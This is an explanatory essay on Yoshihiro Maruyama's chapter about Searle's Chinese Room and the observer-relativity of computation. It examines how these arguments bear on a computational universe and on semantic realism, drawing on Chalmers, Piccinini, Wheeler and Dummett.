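# Yoshihiro Maruyama on Searle's Chinese Room, observer-relativity and semantic realism

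## The chapter and the two arguments of Searle that it revisits

"AI, Quantum Information, and External Semantic Realism" is a twelve-page chapter published in 2016 by the logician and philosopher Yoshihiro Maruyama. He re-examines two arguments that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) made against the idea that a computer could have a mind just by running a program. In one, Searle claims that computation exists only relative to an observer. Maruyama concludes from this claim that the universe cannot fundamentally be a computation, unless we give up the belief that the world exists independently of anyone observing or describing it. The other is the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers Chinese questions by following rules but understands no Chinese. Maruyama concludes from it that Searle has to be a realist about meaning, someone who holds that a sentence's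 meaning lies in the conditions that make it true, whether or not anyone could recognise that they hold.

Both conclusions are conditional. Maruyama is less concerned with whether computers understand anything than with what else a person must believe if they accept Searle's reasons for thinking that computers do not. This account of his reasoning relies on the abstracts of 2013 and 2016, which give his conclusions and name the principles behind them. The premises connecting the principles to the conclusions are reconstructed from Searle and the other authors Maruyama cites.

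### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could do the same because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in artificial intelligence concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how human beings understand stories. Searle (1980) set out to refute both claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

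Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses about it, and he did not object to that view.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined himself doing what the computer does. He is locked in a room, knows no Chinese, and is not even confident that he could tell written Chinese from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese text, then a second batch with rules, in English, for matching its symbols with those of the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for handing back certain Chinese symbols in response to others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script,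 the second a story, the third questions, the rules the program, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those in the ordinary way. Short retellings tend to leave out this half of the story, which works as a control. The same person produces both sets of answers, and they look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories.

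Searle argued that, as far as Chinese is concerned, he has everything that a computer running the program has. If the program gives him no understanding, it gives the computer none either. He concluded that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He was more guarded about the claim that programs explain human understanding, admitting that he had not shown it to be false, only that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

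Philosophers usually discuss all this in terms of syntax and semantics. Syntax concerns the form of symbols and the rules for combining and transforming them by form alone, while semantics concerns what the symbols mean. A third term, intentionality, has nothing special to do with intending. It is the feature of certain mental states by which they are about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle's 1984 version of the argument, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, runs roughly as follows:

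1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The thought experiment is there to support premise 3.

Searle still held that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines that think. He allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and that people might one day build an artefact that thinks, provided it had causal powers equal to the brain's. But he denied that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program. He saw no more reason to expect understanding from a computer simulation of understanding than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet.

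Searle had already heard most of the standard objections while presenting the argument at universities. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answered by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, but he still does not know that the stories are about hamburgers, so Searle thought that nothing in the system knows it. Defenders of the robot reply put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle took this as a tacit admission that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that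 he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact and is still only matching shapes.

His answer to the systems reply looks like the weaker of the two. It assumes that if anything in the man's head understands Chinese, the man must. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and David Cole both denied this, because memorising the rules might produce something like two persons in one head. The English speaker's ignorance would then be no evidence about the Chinese speaker. Jerry Fodor objected to Searle's answer to the robot reply, arguing that Searle had shown only that a little man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every causal link would be wrong.

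Searle spends only a few lines on a further objection, the other minds reply, but it matters a good deal for Maruyama. According to this reply, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so to be consistent we must also credit understanding to a computer that behaves as well as they do. Searle responded that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding cannot consist in computation and its output, because both can occur without it. He thus separated understanding from every public sign of it. The British philosopher Michael Dummett held that the two cannot be separated in this way, and Maruyama's claim about realism starts from that disagreement.

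### The argument from observer-relativity

In 1980 Searle took it for granted that a computer manipulates symbols and asked only whether that was enough for a mind. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he decided that he had assumed too much. The address separated three questions that people tend to confuse. The first was whether the mind is a program, and Searle answered no because of the Chinese room. The second was whether a computer can simulate the brain's operations, and he answered yes, in the same sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. The third was whether the brain itself is a digital computer, and he could not say what sort of fact would make the answer yes.

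Searle called a feature intrinsic if it exists whatever anyone thinks about it, as with hearts pumping blood or leaves carrying out photosynthesis. He argued that computation is instead observer-relative, meaning that, like money, it exists only because someone treats or interprets a thing in a certain way. On his view, a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because somebody assigns it that role. He developed the point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a chapter called "The Critique of Cognitive Reason".

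Searle said explicitly that this was a new argument. With the Chinese room he had tried to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and now he was arguing that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, answering a review from March 1990, he described the new point as different from the Chinese room but a natural extension of it.

"Natural extension" may be a little generous, since one can accept either argument and reject the other. Even if a laptop manipulates symbols whether or not anyone interprets it, the man in the room still wouldn't understand Chinese. And even if Searle is right that things compute only relative to an observer, a machine might still have meaningful states if meaning comes from causal connections with the world, because those connections don't depend on anyone's calling the machine a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia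 of Philosophy includes a version of this idea, that perhaps a computer's semantics must come from causes and need not come from syntax.

The later argument is also more radical. If the Chinese room argument works, strong AI is false. If computation is observer-relative, no fact about the machine itself, apart from its users, could make strong AI true or false. This difference matters for David Chalmers's well-known parody of the Chinese room. Chalmers argues, in parody, that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. His point is that a running program, unlike a program on paper, is a physical process with causal powers. This is a fair criticism of the move from premise 1 to the conclusion, but it requires a fact about which program a machine is running, and Searle had denied that there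 is one by the time Chalmers wrote in 1996.

Searle already held parts of the later view in 1980. He remarked that the brain is of course a digital computer, "since everything is a digital computer", and that an observer can treat what goes into and comes out of a stomach as information. He used these remarks to show that being a computer could not be what makes something a mind. He had not yet said that the syntax, as well as the meaning, comes from the observer, and he later said that he should have seen this ten years earlier.

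For Maruyama, the two arguments probably differ most importantly in scope. The Chinese room argument concerns understanding, so it does not apply to stars or atoms unless someone credits them with minds. The observer-relativity argument is about brains, but it also applies to every other physical system, and therefore to the universe as a whole, which the physicists David Deutsch and Seth Lloyd have described in terms of quantum information.

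It also leaves Searle with an unusual combination of views. The philosopher Ronald Endicott called the 1992 book's treatment of syntax an "unabashed anti-realism" and contrasted it with Searle's earlier work. Yet Searle was a firm realist about the physical world, and he needed to be, because his objection that computation is not part of the world as it is in itself works only if there is such a world. If Maruyama is right, Searle must also be a realist about meaning.

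### From the 2013 talk to the 2016 chapter

Maruyama first presented this material on 21 September 2013 at the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference at St Antony's College, Oxford. PT-AI's *Programme Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013) lists his talk as "AI, Quantum Information, and Semantic Realism", with a subtitle about the boundary between geometric and algebraic intelligence. The organiser, Vincent Müller, later edited the conference papers into a book, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*. Müller (2016) reported there that 103 people or teams had submitted extended abstracts, of which referees accepted 34. Authors then openly reviewed one another's full papers, which led to nine more rejections. The book has 33 papers, and Maruyama's is the first in the part on information.

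The abstract changed between the talk and the book, in some places substantively. In 2013 Maruyama wrote that Searle's argument and a paradox of infinite regress posed "critical challenges" to the quantum view of the universe. By 2016 he had concluded more definitely that the view of the universe as a computation is incompatible with Searle's realism about the external world, though it might be tenable if one follows the physicist John Wheeler in giving up that realism. This accounts for the word "external" in the new title. Searle now has to be a realist about both the world and meaning, a combination Maruyama calls "external semantic realism".

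The talk's abstract also traced Searle's commitment to semantic realism to his idea of intentionality, whereas the published abstract traces it to the nature of the Chinese room argument itself. The later claim is harder for Searle to escape, since he could answer the earlier one by revising his theory of intentionality and still keep the Chinese room argument.

Maruyama had compared the contrast between geometric and algebraic intelligence to the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between substance and function. He dropped this contrast from the title and abstract and replaced it with a Kantian distinction between statistical AI, as the AI of "sensibility", and symbolic AI, as the AI of "understanding". He also added a discussion of a quantum version of the Chinese room.

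Maruyama's other work helps make sense of the geometric and algebraic pairing. He gave the talk nearly four years before receiving his Oxford doctorate in computer science, which Nagoya University dates to May 2017. His thesis, *Meaning and duality*, is mostly mathematics. By duality he means a systematic correspondence between two kinds of structure, such as spaces and algebras, that lets one translate facts about one into facts about the other. He suggested that the opposition between realism and antirealism in philosophy resembles these mathematical cases, and hoped that duality might soften it. The quantum physics in the chapter about Searle was also close to his daily work. In *Publications*, he names his supervisors as Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke, who had worked together on categorical quantum mechanics, a reformulation of quantum theory in the abstract mathematics of structures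 and the maps between them.

Maruyama took his first two degrees at Kyoto University and later returned there as an assistant professor. He then became a senior lecturer at the Australian National University, and now gives his post as associate professor at Nagoya. Kyoto University's *Yoshihiro Maruyama* describes his project at Kyoto as building "an informational unified image of the world". This need not conflict with his earlier argument that Searle's premises rule out a computational universe, because describing the world in terms of information doesn't require holding that the world is information. He makes this distinction in the chapter, calling the two positions weak and strong information physics.

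The chapter seems to have attracted very little discussion, and no published reply devoted to it has been found. Its most direct sequel is Maruyama's own five-page paper "Quantum Pancomputationalism and Statistical Data Science" (2018), in the proceedings of a later conference in the same series.

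## Whether the universe can be a computer if computation depends on an observer

Searle's comparison of computation with money depends on a contrast with intrinsic features such as mass. If everybody stopped treating a banknote as money, it would no longer be money but would keep its mass.

Observer-relative facts can still be objective. As Searle (1995) noted in *The Construction of Social Reality*, it is an objective fact that the paper in his pocket is a five-dollar bill. But the fact holds because of what people believe and do, and no chemical test of the paper could establish it. Likewise, he claimed that a laptop's computing depends on people, without denying that it computes.

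A simple circuit shows why someone might think computation depends on an observer. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a circuit with two inputs and one output, each at either a low voltage (0.2–0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0–1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. To treat the circuit as doing logic, an engineer has to decide which voltage stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

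| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading if high is 1 | Reading if high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If high voltage stands for 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The wiring and voltages are the same in both cases. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950.

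Searle's own example, from his 1990 address, was much more extreme. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would also be running every other program, including any that the brain runs.

A rock is a simpler example of the trick, taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. In the morning sun, the rock warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the other two 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. A wall has far more states to label. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued along these lines that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a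 machine with a fixed, finite set of states) that has no inputs or outputs.

Searle's case doesn't depend on the wall example, though. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring causal relations between program states. But any definition would still mention symbols, and he saw this as the deeper problem because "symbol" does not name a physical feature as "mass" does. The philosopher John Preston also separates these two arguments. The distinction matters because most replies to Searle concern the wall.

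### Maruyama's argument and Wheeler's way out

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. Searle accepted a harmless version, since he thought an observer could treat anything as a computer. Maruyama is concerned with the ontic version, on which the universe is a computation at its most fundamental level. Early defenders of this version, such as Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin, pictured the universe as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update step by step according to the states of their neighbours. Ordinary computation of this kind is poorly suited to quantum mechanics, which helped motivate the theory of quantum computing, to which Deutsch contributed in 1985. Lloyd describes the universe as a quantum computer, which works on qubits, units that can be in combinations of 0 and 1.

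Reconstructed step by step, Maruyama's argument is short:

1. Computation is observer-relative.
2. The universe is, at bottom, a computation.
3. So what the universe is at bottom depends on observers.
4. But the world is what it is independently of observers.

The last two lines contradict each other. Line 4 is external realism, which has to cover what the world is like as well as the fact that it exists. Searle's realism covers both, because he held that the number of electrons in a hydrogen atom is independent of human opinion. He also held line 1, so he has to reject line 2.

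Searle's account of how the world fits together makes the conflict sharper. He begins with particles in fields of force. Some of these form living systems, some living systems evolve nervous systems, and some nervous systems produce consciousness, and with it the ability to represent things. Money and computation can exist only after that. If the particles themselves consisted of computation, observers would have to exist before the particles they are made of.

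The argument counts against only some of what physicists say about a computational universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the empirical claim that some computational formalism describes all fundamental physical quantities exactly from the metaphysical claim that the physical world is made of computation or information. Searle could accept the empirical claim, because an exact description of a thing can depend on us even if the thing does not. He would disagree only with someone who adds that the computation runs on nothing more basic.

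Maruyama allows one way of keeping such a view, which is to give up line 4. His example is John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit". Wheeler held that physical things, the "it", come from answers to yes-or-no questions, the "bits". He took the elementary yes-or-no quantum event to be the building block of the universe, and called it an abstract entity with no location in space or time. If the world's basic nature already depends on observation, then computation's dependence on observation is no objection to a computational universe.

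This would be a serious problem for Searle, who regarded realism as a presupposition of science and of any sane philosophy. It would also remove the contrast his original argument relied on, that hearts pump blood intrinsically whereas brains compute only relative to an observer. If everything is relative to an observer, then so is the pumping of blood, and brains might be computers in as good a sense as hearts are pumps.

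Fredkin proposed that our universe is a simulation running on a computer in another universe, whose physics we cannot investigate. This only postpones the problem. The observers on whom the computation depends could live in that other universe, and our world would still be independent of us. But their universe could be a computation only if it also had observers outside it, so at some point there would have to be a world that isn't a computation.

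### Does computation really need an observer?

Chalmers's account of computation is the most direct challenge to the first line of the argument, and if that line is false, the contradiction doesn't arise. He requires more than a match between physical states and the states of a program. Each state must cause the next, the system must be able to go through the right steps from other starting points, and separate parts of the program must correspond to separate physical parts. The rock fails because the sun warms it. Being at temperature T does not cause it to reach T+1, and in the evening a rock at T would cool instead. The wall fails for a similar reason. The pattern Searle finds in its molecules may match one run of WordStar, but it needn't match what WordStar would have done if the user had pressed a different key.

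The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini sets a stricter condition. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do. The mechanism itself must have the function of processing its states by rules that could also operate in other materials. Rocks and walls have no such function. An advantage of this account is that it allows for mistakes. A faulty calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 has failed to add, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed some other function.

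Both accounts avoid the conclusion that a wall runs a word processor, but they have opposite implications for whether the universe can be a computer. Chalmers accepts that everything computes something, because everything has a causal structure. If he is right, a computational universe needs no observer, and Maruyama's argument fails at its first step. If Piccinini is right, very few things compute, and it is hard to see what could give the universe as a whole the function of computing. Maruyama's conclusion would then be true, but for a reason unrelated to observers.

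It is also difficult to get from Chalmers's account to a universe that is entirely computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Neal Anderson and Piccinini's point that even a computer chip can be described in 0s and 1s only by ignoring much of its physical causal structure. A similar description of the universe would leave out a good part of what it is like at its most detailed level.

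None of this resolves the ambiguity of the AND/OR gate. Swapping the labels changes neither the gate's causes nor what it would do in other circumstances, so both readings meet Chalmers's conditions. Piccinini regards relabelling as something an observer does that leaves the machine's workings unchanged. That seems right, but it doesn't make one of the labels correct. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) conclude that mechanistic accounts narrow the observer's choice without removing it. They say the same about appeals to evolution, because a mechanism that natural selection favours for what it does can keep the same evolved role and still support incompatible computational descriptions.

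Fresco and colleagues argue that an observer can't choose the list of physical inputs and outputs, because that list is an ordinary scientific hypothesis about the circuit. The gate can therefore be AND or OR, but not a word processor. Some circuits leave no choice at all. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is still a NOT gate after the labels are swapped. Any circuit built entirely from parts with this property has it too. Bishop and Nasuto concede that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex, though they insist that some choice of labels always remains.

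The gate therefore supports Searle less than it seems to. Its two readings differ only in whether high counts as 1 or 0, which is rather like choosing which direction along a line to call positive. The output goes high only when both inputs do, whether or not anyone is watching, and somebody who believes that the universe computes could say this is all they meant. Fresco and colleagues object that "it computes either AND or OR" is too uninformative for a neuroscientist trying to explain what a piece of brain does. They may be right, but a physicist who wants to know whether computation exists without observers doesn't need the extra information.

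A harder case comes from how physical states are grouped before anyone labels them. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, treats this grouping as a separate source of indeterminacy. Suppose a device works with three voltages, and its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium otherwise. The device is an AND gate if low and medium both count as 0 and high counts as 1, but an OR gate if low counts as 0 and medium and high both count as 1. High is 1 and low is 0 on both readings, so the readings don't differ by a swap of labels.

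Even so, both groupings pick out patterns that the device really has, and one could say that it computes both functions. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains exploit this to perform several tasks with a single structure. A description that depends on our choice of concepts may also describe something that doesn't depend on us. In *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, White gives the example of a melting ice cube, which physicists choose to describe by large-scale quantities such as temperature instead of tracking every molecule. The ice melts regardless of which description they choose.

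Searle had an answer to critics of this kind. He said that a carburettor can be brass or steel, but it is defined by a physical effect that only some materials can produce, whereas something is a computer only because someone assigns 0s and 1s to it. This assumes that computation depends on such an assignment, which Chalmers denies. If a computation is a pattern of causes, it can recur in different materials without anyone assigning anything, just as the same knot can occur in rope and in wire. The gates show that physics sometimes leaves open which function a system computes. But neither gate establishes the much stronger claim Maruyama needs, that there would be no computation without observers.

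### A computer that simulates the universe containing it

Maruyama's other objection to pancomputationalism is a paradox of infinite regress. A computer that simulated the entire universe in full detail would have to simulate itself, because it is part of the universe. The simulated computer would also be running a simulation of the universe, which would include another computer, and so on without end.

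Counting states gives the same result without the infinite series. Suppose the computer has N distinguishable states and the rest of the universe has M. If the two can vary independently, the whole universe has N × M states. As long as M is at least 2, this is more than N, so the computer has too few states to represent each state of the universe differently. This assumes a finite universe, since an infinite one could in principle contain a part with as many states as the whole.

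The regress is a good reason to doubt that anything inside a finite universe could simulate all of it, but it doesn't show that the universe isn't a computer. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) describes the view as the claim that the universe is one gigantic computer that continuously computes its next states by following physical laws. Such a computer computes its next state by entering it, so it doesn't need to contain a model of itself, just as a pocket calculator can add without containing a model of itself.

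One might try to rescue the objection with observer-relativity, but this would not start a regress. If the universe computes only under an interpretation, the interpreter has to interpret everything, including their own brain while it is interpreting. But the interpretation can be a general rule, such as one that assigns 1 to every particle spinning one way and 0 to those spinning the other way. The rule would cover the interpreter's own particles without the interpreter having to list them.

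### Weak and strong information physics

These two challenges led Maruyama to distinguish weak information physics, which only describes the world in terms of information, from strong information physics, following Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. For example, some physicists have restated quantum mechanics in the language of quantum information without changing its predictions, which requires only the weak form. If the argument from observer-relativity works, it refutes only the strong form.

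Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, makes much the same distinction between saying that the world is a computer and saying that the world is best described as one. He also argues against the stronger claim without appealing to observers. The same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, so if computation alone determined physical reality, a computer simulation of a physical event would be identical to the event, which he considers absurd. It does sound absurd for a rainstorm, since simulating one doesn't make the programmer wet. But the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already believes that we live in a simulation, because they could answer that the programmer is outside the simulation, and that a simulation complete enough to include people would include people who get wet in the rain.

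Maruyama returned to the connection between AI and physics a year after the chapter appeared. Maruyama, in *The Dynamics of Duality* (2017), concludes that "if artificial intelligence is impossible, information physics is impossible, too." His reasoning concerns uncomputable problems, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that one such problem is to decide, for any given formula of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. The argument then goes as follows:

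1. Suppose that the human mind can solve an uncomputable problem.
2. Human beings are part of the universe, so something in the universe can solve that problem.
3. If a computer could simulate the universe, it could solve the problem too, by simulating the human beings who solve it.
4. No computer can do that, so no computer can simulate the universe, and the universe is not computational.

Replacing the ordinary computer with a quantum one doesn't help. A quantum computer can be much faster at some tasks, but it can't solve any problem that is uncomputable for an ordinary machine.

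The supposition in the first step comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They relied on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical truth unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the unprovable statement is true, so their minds cannot be such systems. A standard objection is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and we may not know that about a system as complicated as our own minds. Maruyama notes that many people have criticised the argument, and says that Lucas and Penrose may be wrong about AI. He claims only that if they are right about minds, physics has to give up the idea of a computational universe.

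If they are right that no computer can simulate the universe, that would refute both strong information physics and the empirical claim that some computational formalism describes the world exactly. The argument from observer-relativity does not affect the empirical claim.

But "impossible" in Maruyama's slogan has to mean what Lucas and Penrose mean by it, that no computer could even reproduce what the mind does. Searle allowed that a computer could simulate the brain, and denied only that the simulation would understand anything. Maruyama's argument can't start from Searle's position, because a mind that a computer can simulate isn't solving uncomputable problems. One could consistently believe both that a computer could simulate everything in the universe, including human brains, and that no program understands Chinese.

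Searle did little to defend this concession. He thought it followed trivially from the principle that a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. That leaves open whether everything the brain does can be described this way. Penrose thinks it can't. If he is right, Maruyama's conclusion about physics follows, but the Chinese room plays no part in establishing it.

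## Why the Chinese room commits Searle to a realist theory of meaning

Suppose somebody says that it rained a hundred million years ago today on the spot where Oxford now stands. Any rain left no trace, and no evidence will ever settle the matter. Most people would still say that the sentence is either true or false and that they know what it means. Semantic realism fits this reaction because it identifies the sentence's meaning with the condition that would make it true, rain falling there on that day, whether or not anyone could recognise that it fell. Semantic antirealists hold that a sentence's meaning cannot go beyond what speakers can recognise or verify, so they see no guarantee that the sentence about Oxford is either true or false.

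The disagreement affects which arguments people accept. Dummett's model was the dispute in mathematics between realists and intuitionists. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a mathematician shows that some theorem follows if the conjecture is true, and also follows if it is false. A realist would say that she has proved the theorem, because the conjecture must be either true or false. An intuitionist would say that she hasn't, unless somebody has also proved or refuted the conjecture. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett wanted to treat other disputes about realism in the same way, one subject at a time, so that a person might be an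 antirealist about arithmetic but a realist about the past.

### Dummett's manifestation argument

Dummett took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that meaning is use. He concluded that understanding a language must be something a speaker can show fully by using it, a requirement known as the manifestation principle. His argument against semantic realism starts from there:

1. To know what a sentence means is to understand it, and speakers must be able to show that understanding fully in their use of the sentence.
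2. If semantic realism is true, understanding a sentence is knowing which condition would make it true.
3. Speakers show that they know such a condition by accepting the sentence when they recognise that the condition holds, and rejecting it when they recognise that it doesn't.
4. According to the realist, some of these conditions can hold although nobody is able to recognise that they do.
5. Nothing that speakers do could show that they know a condition of that kind.
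6. So the meaning of a sentence does not consist in a condition of that kind.

In *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, the philosopher Haim Gaifman (1996) illustrates the third step with the concept of a prime number. People show they grasp the concept by being able to work out whether any given number is prime, which they can do by trying to divide it by smaller numbers. But no such procedure would let anyone check all the even numbers.

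The sentence about rain over Oxford is a less clear case, because Dummett allowed that a past event may be recognisable in principle if somebody would have observed it had they been there. He might therefore have accepted that the sentence is true or false. Mathematics supplies his best examples, because nobody could ever have been in a position to inspect infinitely many even numbers.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. Dummett's reason was that words get their meaning only from what we do with them: "No hidden power confers these meanings on them." If understanding included something that never showed up in use, two people could always use a word in the same way but mean different things by it, and they would have no way of finding out.

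A realist could reply that understanding is a state that explains how people use a language, and that their use is only evidence for it, just as physicists have evidence for particles they cannot see. Dummett answered that a theory of meaning has to say what a person's understanding consists in, and that systematising the evidence doesn't do this. Gaifman thinks this answer begs the question, because anyone who demands an account of understanding purely in terms of abilities to recognise truth has already adopted an antirealist standard.

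Gaifman also argues that intuitionists fail to meet the standard themselves. They accept that a number that is short to write down but astronomically large must be either prime or not, because checking would take only finitely many steps. But the steps could outnumber the nanoseconds in the life of the solar system, so nobody will ever complete the check and thereby show that they can recognise the answer. Intuitionists say that the answer is recognisable "in principle", but this relies on a prior conviction that finite procedures have definite results, however long they are. Realists have a similar conviction about infinite totalities. If Gaifman is right, a theory of language can't decide between the two.

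### From the Chinese room to external semantic realism

Searle's position is close to the one that Dummett rejected, since his answer to the other minds reply separated understanding from behaviour. Maruyama names the manifestation principle and says that it commits Searle to semantic realism. The steps between are probably these:

1. The room uses Chinese exactly as a native speaker does.
2. If speakers can show their understanding fully in use, then anything that uses Chinese exactly as a native speaker does understands it too.
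3. Searle says that the native speaker understands Chinese and the room does not.
4. So Searle must reject the manifestation principle.
5. That principle was what confined meaning to conditions that speakers can recognise, so by rejecting it Searle commits himself to semantic realism.

Added to the external realism that Searle needs for his argument about computation, this makes him an external semantic realist.

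External and semantic realism seem to be separate commitments. Someone could believe that the weather over prehistoric Oxford was one way or the other, and still think that human sentences can mean nothing beyond what humans could verify. Dummett would have rejected this separation because of what Maruyama describes as his "constitution thesis", that semantic realism or antirealism gives the corresponding metaphysical view its content. If Dummett was right, Searle's external realism already committed him to semantic realism, without the Chinese room.

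Searle would hardly have objected to this conclusion. He defended the correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it corresponds to the facts (Quillette 2025). One can hold this theory of truth without saying that meaning consists in truth conditions. But combined with external realism, it brings him close to semantic realism, since the facts that make statements true could then include some that nobody can discover. If Maruyama's argument works, Searle could not have given up realism about truth and meaning while keeping the Chinese room.

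Roger Vergauwen connected Searle with Dummett before Maruyama did, in his 1993 book *A Metalogical Theory of Reference*. According to a 2009 summary on the blog Pirates and Revolutionaries, *Vergauwen, A Metalogical Theory of Reference, Introduction, §11*, Vergauwen took the Chinese room to concern the relation between language and reality, and thought Searle had explained that relation too biologically. He proposed a "metalogical realism", based on the logician's notion of a model, and held that it survives Dummett's criticisms. Vergauwen was defending a form of realism, whereas Maruyama asks what Searle has to accept.

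### Could Searle reject the principle without becoming a realist?

Two objections to this argument seem serious, though neither appears in Maruyama's abstracts. One concerns the last step. The manifestation principle is a premise in an argument against semantic realism, so rejecting it undermines that argument but doesn't show that realism is true. Searle could reject the principle and still be an antirealist for some other reason.

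Brouwer seems to have been an antirealist of this kind. He thought that mathematical objects are constructions that each mathematician carries out in his or her own mind, and that a mathematical statement is true only if somebody can construct a proof of it. That rules out truths that nobody can recognise, and Maruyama counts Brouwer as an antirealist in Dummett's sense. But Brouwer didn't require mathematicians to be able to show their constructions to anyone else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett found this part of intuitionism unconvincing because it seems to identify the meaning of a mathematical term with an object that only one person can reach.

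A follower of Brouwer could agree with Searle about the room. Suppose the questions are about arithmetic. The man gives correct answers in Chinese but performs no corresponding mental construction, so on Brouwer's view he understands nothing. The same follower would deny that an arithmetical statement can be true if it cannot be proved. The follower can therefore accept the Chinese room while rejecting both the manifestation principle and semantic realism, so the paper's argument has a gap.

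Searle himself may not have been able to use this gap. To extend Brouwer's view from numbers to rain, he would have to say that the meaning of "it is raining" lies in private experiences by which a speaker could recognise rain. He could say this without giving up external realism, but it would fit badly with his belief that true statements correspond to facts that hold regardless of anyone's experience. So Maruyama is probably right that Searle was an external semantic realist. But the reasons come mostly from Searle's views about truth and the world, and someone who accepts only the Chinese room argument can still follow Brouwer.

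The man in the room can tell that he understands no Chinese, although people outside cannot. The Chinese room depends on facts like this one, which are hidden from the public but which someone can recognise, whereas semantic realism allows for facts that nobody can recognise.

### Does the room really use Chinese as a native speaker does?

The other objection is to the first step. The room matches a native speaker in written answers to written questions, but using a language involves more than that. Native speakers of Chinese say that it is raining when they see rain, and pass the salt when someone asks for it. Gaifman's example of a test that would satisfy Dummett is similar. In ordinary light, a speaker accepts "this is red" when the object in front of them is red and rejects it when it isn't. The man in the room would fail this test, because nobody has connected his Chinese symbols with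 anything he sees.

Someone who accepts the manifestation principle can therefore deny that the room understands Chinese, by arguing that its use of Chinese is incomplete. Dummett might well have done so. Much like Searle, he held that one can completely master a formal procedure without understanding what it is about. He also said that a speaker who understands does not merely react as trained, the way someone acting on "a post-hypnotic suggestion" does.

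Maruyama could answer this, and strengthen the argument, by starting from Searle's response to the robot reply. Searle also denied that the robot understands Chinese, though it could say that it is raining when it rains. If a robot's use of Chinese matched a native speaker's in everything it said and did, Searle's verdict would conflict with the manifestation principle after all.

Another way to repair it is to use an example from mathematics. If someone asks the room in Chinese whether 221 is prime, the man can follow rules that amount to trying out divisors, and hand back the symbol for "no" (221 is 13 times 17). He could do this for any number a native speaker could. Deciding such questions was supposed to show that a person grasps "prime number", and the man can do it without a camera.

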